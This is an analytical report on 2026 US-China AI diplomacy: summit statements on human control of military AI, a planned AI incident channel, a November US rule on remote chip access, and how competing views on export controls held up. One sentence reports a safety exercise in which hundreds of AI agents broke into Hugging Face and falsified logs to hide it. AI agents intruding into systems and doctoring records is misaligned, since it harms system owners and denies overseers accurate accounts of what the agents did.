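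Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent credited the talks to the American lead in AI. His explanation partly fits Mythos, an American model that may have shown Beijing what falling behind could mean. But the United States had been ahead for years without getting such talks, and Mythos frightened Washington too. Fear of a shared danger could have brought the two governments together regardless of who was ahead.

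Any agreement in May to hold an AI dialogue was informal. The White House's list of results from Beijing didn't mention AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication about AI risks among the results of the May and September summits, but doesn't specify which summit produced it.

### September 2026

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of the dialogue in New York on 20 September. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, who attended, said nobody raised export controls, according to The Korea Times. The next day Bessent said the two governments had agreed to open a communication line for AI incidents and would discuss AI again in Shenzhen about two months later, according to ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

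At the White House that week, Xi said that AI should always stay under human control. Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) interpreted this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments then published lists of results that included the dialogue and the incident channel.

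Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution found the silence about chips "especially strange" because Xi had regularly raised the controls with Biden. He thinks Beijing now worries less about the controls because its own chip industry has made progress. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests that both governments kept quiet because any visible compromise would have angered people at home. Greer also said the American side had ruled out negotiating over national security controls in the trade talks, so Chinese officials may have seen little point in raising them.

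Beijing hadn't dropped the grievance. After the summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries shouldn't "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI. But according to Greer, Chinese officials had just held an AI session without complaining about chips. American participants say Chinese officials did complain about them in Geneva.

### The November rule and the Shenzhen summit

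On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later BIS released the rule on remote access to chips, the newest restriction on Chinese AI. Bessent's department leads the AI talks with China, and it also wrote this rule with the National Security Council, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports.

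China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). According to The Business Times, Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics warned that any understanding at the Shenzhen summit could be harder to sustain if Beijing treated the rule as a new restriction rather than the closing of a loophole.

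Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate better to guard against AI's safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

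Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would cover far more than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But both governments published the Lima statement, whereas no written statement from the talks includes the Shenzhen understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so Washington will have no text to cite if Chinese officials later deny or reinterpret it.

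The leaders did declare with President Putin that nobody can win a nuclear war, and the three agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. However, Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) calls three-way negotiations neither fair nor realistic for now, because China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia.

So the new chip rule did not stop the summit or the friendly statements. But such statements are easy for leaders to make, and any damage from the rule would be more likely to appear in officials' follow-up work.

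### Whether anything is working yet

The incident channel doesn't seem to be operating. On 10 November, Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, and neither government has since publicly indicated that it is operating.

A working channel could be used to send warnings. Triolo told VOA that one likely reason for a warning would be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in the other country. During a recent safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. If American agents did this to a Chinese company, Beijing might well suspect an attack.

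US and Chinese officials have held at least one session of the dialogue, in New York. China's commerce ministry counts that session as the first, but on 8 October the foreign ministry declined to say when the new mechanism would hold its first meeting, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* (2026). The next session was due on 27 November, Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of early December, there was no clear public sign that it had taken place. Officials could have met without publicity or postponed the session, and a postponement alone would not show that the chip rule caused it.

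China hasn't clearly retaliated for the rule either. It could have let the mineral ban return by allowing its suspension to expire on 27 November, but on 24 November it extended the suspension for another two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund cautioned that China's general licensing rules and its ban on supplying the American military remain in place, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

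On 30 November China announced export controls on some advanced robots, to take effect on 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) calls them a tit-for-tat response to American restrictions on robots in July. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, sees them as part of a wider Chinese effort to control technologies in which Chinese companies play a key role. The timing is consistent with a connection to the chip rule, but the ministry cited the robots' military uses as the reason for the controls.

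A day later China's commerce ministry included the rule in a long list of complaints about American policy, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. The ministry announced no measure against the rule. James Chen of Tamkang University in Taipei told CNA that Beijing had prepared for the worst but preferred to wait for Washington's next move. Beijing won't have to wait long, since Trump says that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the suspension of the mineral ban ends on 27 January.

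### Other reasons for the change

China may have been calm about export controls in September partly because its companies had ways around them. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese companies get 24 percent of their AI computing resources from rented capacity abroad and another 22 percent from smuggled chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. The November rule targets the rented capacity. Since its release, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has abandoned a $150 million deal for data centre capacity in Indonesia. Another developer, Zhipu AI, may have to delay its next model until 2027.

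If Chan is right that confidence in Chinese chips made Beijing more relaxed, Beijing could bring its old complaints back into the AI talks if it faces a real shortage of computing power. Supporters of the controls would expect the same shortage to make Beijing more interested in limits on both countries. The coming months should give better evidence on this than September did, if Washington enforces the rule.

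American politics affected both the controls and the talks. Jensen Huang's resignation over his relationship with a suspected Chinese agent weakened the most prominent opponent of chip controls just before the November rule. Bessent was openly frustrated with the Commerce Department, which he thought was too slow to restrict certain exports. Trump had his own reasons to talk about guardrails, since a series of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. A president under these pressures might tighten chip controls and seek a safety understanding in the same week without either decision causing the other.

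Washington's need for Chinese minerals also discouraged new technology controls for about a year after Busan. The 2026 AI talks therefore took place during a trade truce, which makes it hard to separate the effects of steady chip policy from those of lower tariffs and regular summits.

### How the five positions fared

Two of the eleven changes in American controls were followed within three months by a new public commitment on AI from both leaders, if we count the vague statements in Shenzhen. Both changes were tightenings, but this is not evidence that tightening helps. Seven of the eleven changes were tightenings, so if the two commitments had fallen at random among the changes, both would have followed a tightening 38 percent of the time (7/11 × 6/10). Both also came at summits that diplomats had been preparing for other reasons. With a limit of nine months instead of three, the September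 2026 agreement would count in favour of the H200 opening, which was a loosening.

Supporters of a large American lead can point out that China kept talking under the controls. But their main prediction, that China would accept serious limits once it was far behind, is untested because the American lead never grew to the 18 or 24 months that Chris McGuire wants. VOA reports that in autumn 2026 McGuire said the modest September results might be close to the most that relations would allow while China thought it could catch up. Critics of the controls would also expect modest results, because they think China distrusts American intentions.

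The critics' best evidence is Geneva, where discussion of the controls took up time that the Americans wanted to spend on safety. The Lima statement and the New York session count against the claim that no progress is possible while the controls remain. The milder claim that the controls make progress slower and smaller is still plausible. Washington has never tested it by offering to ease the controls in return for a safety commitment. Evidence that Beijing cancelled the November session because of the new rule would give the critics their clearest case since Geneva.

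Selling older chips has given Washington little influence to use in AI talks. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 from China. On 20 November Trump said he would accept selling no chips at all, then warned that China would make its own if the United States stopped selling them. A threat to stop sales has little force because China is already restricting its purchases.

Keeping chips out of safety talks has the best record so far. The New York session led to a dialogue and a planned incident channel after Washington had refused to negotiate over the controls. In Lima, Biden and Xi argued about chips and still agreed on nuclear weapons. But these are modest results on subjects where the two governments already had similar interests, so they were the easiest test of the approach. The separation is also incomplete, because the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations and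 the US Treasury, which leads it, has imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups.

Neither government has tried to negotiate an agreement about the chips themselves. The Busan truce is the closest they have come, because each side suspended export restrictions in exchange for the other doing the same. It required no inspections because each government could see whether the other had suspended its rules and whether the goods arrived. A promise about how Chinese or American companies use their chips would be much harder to check.
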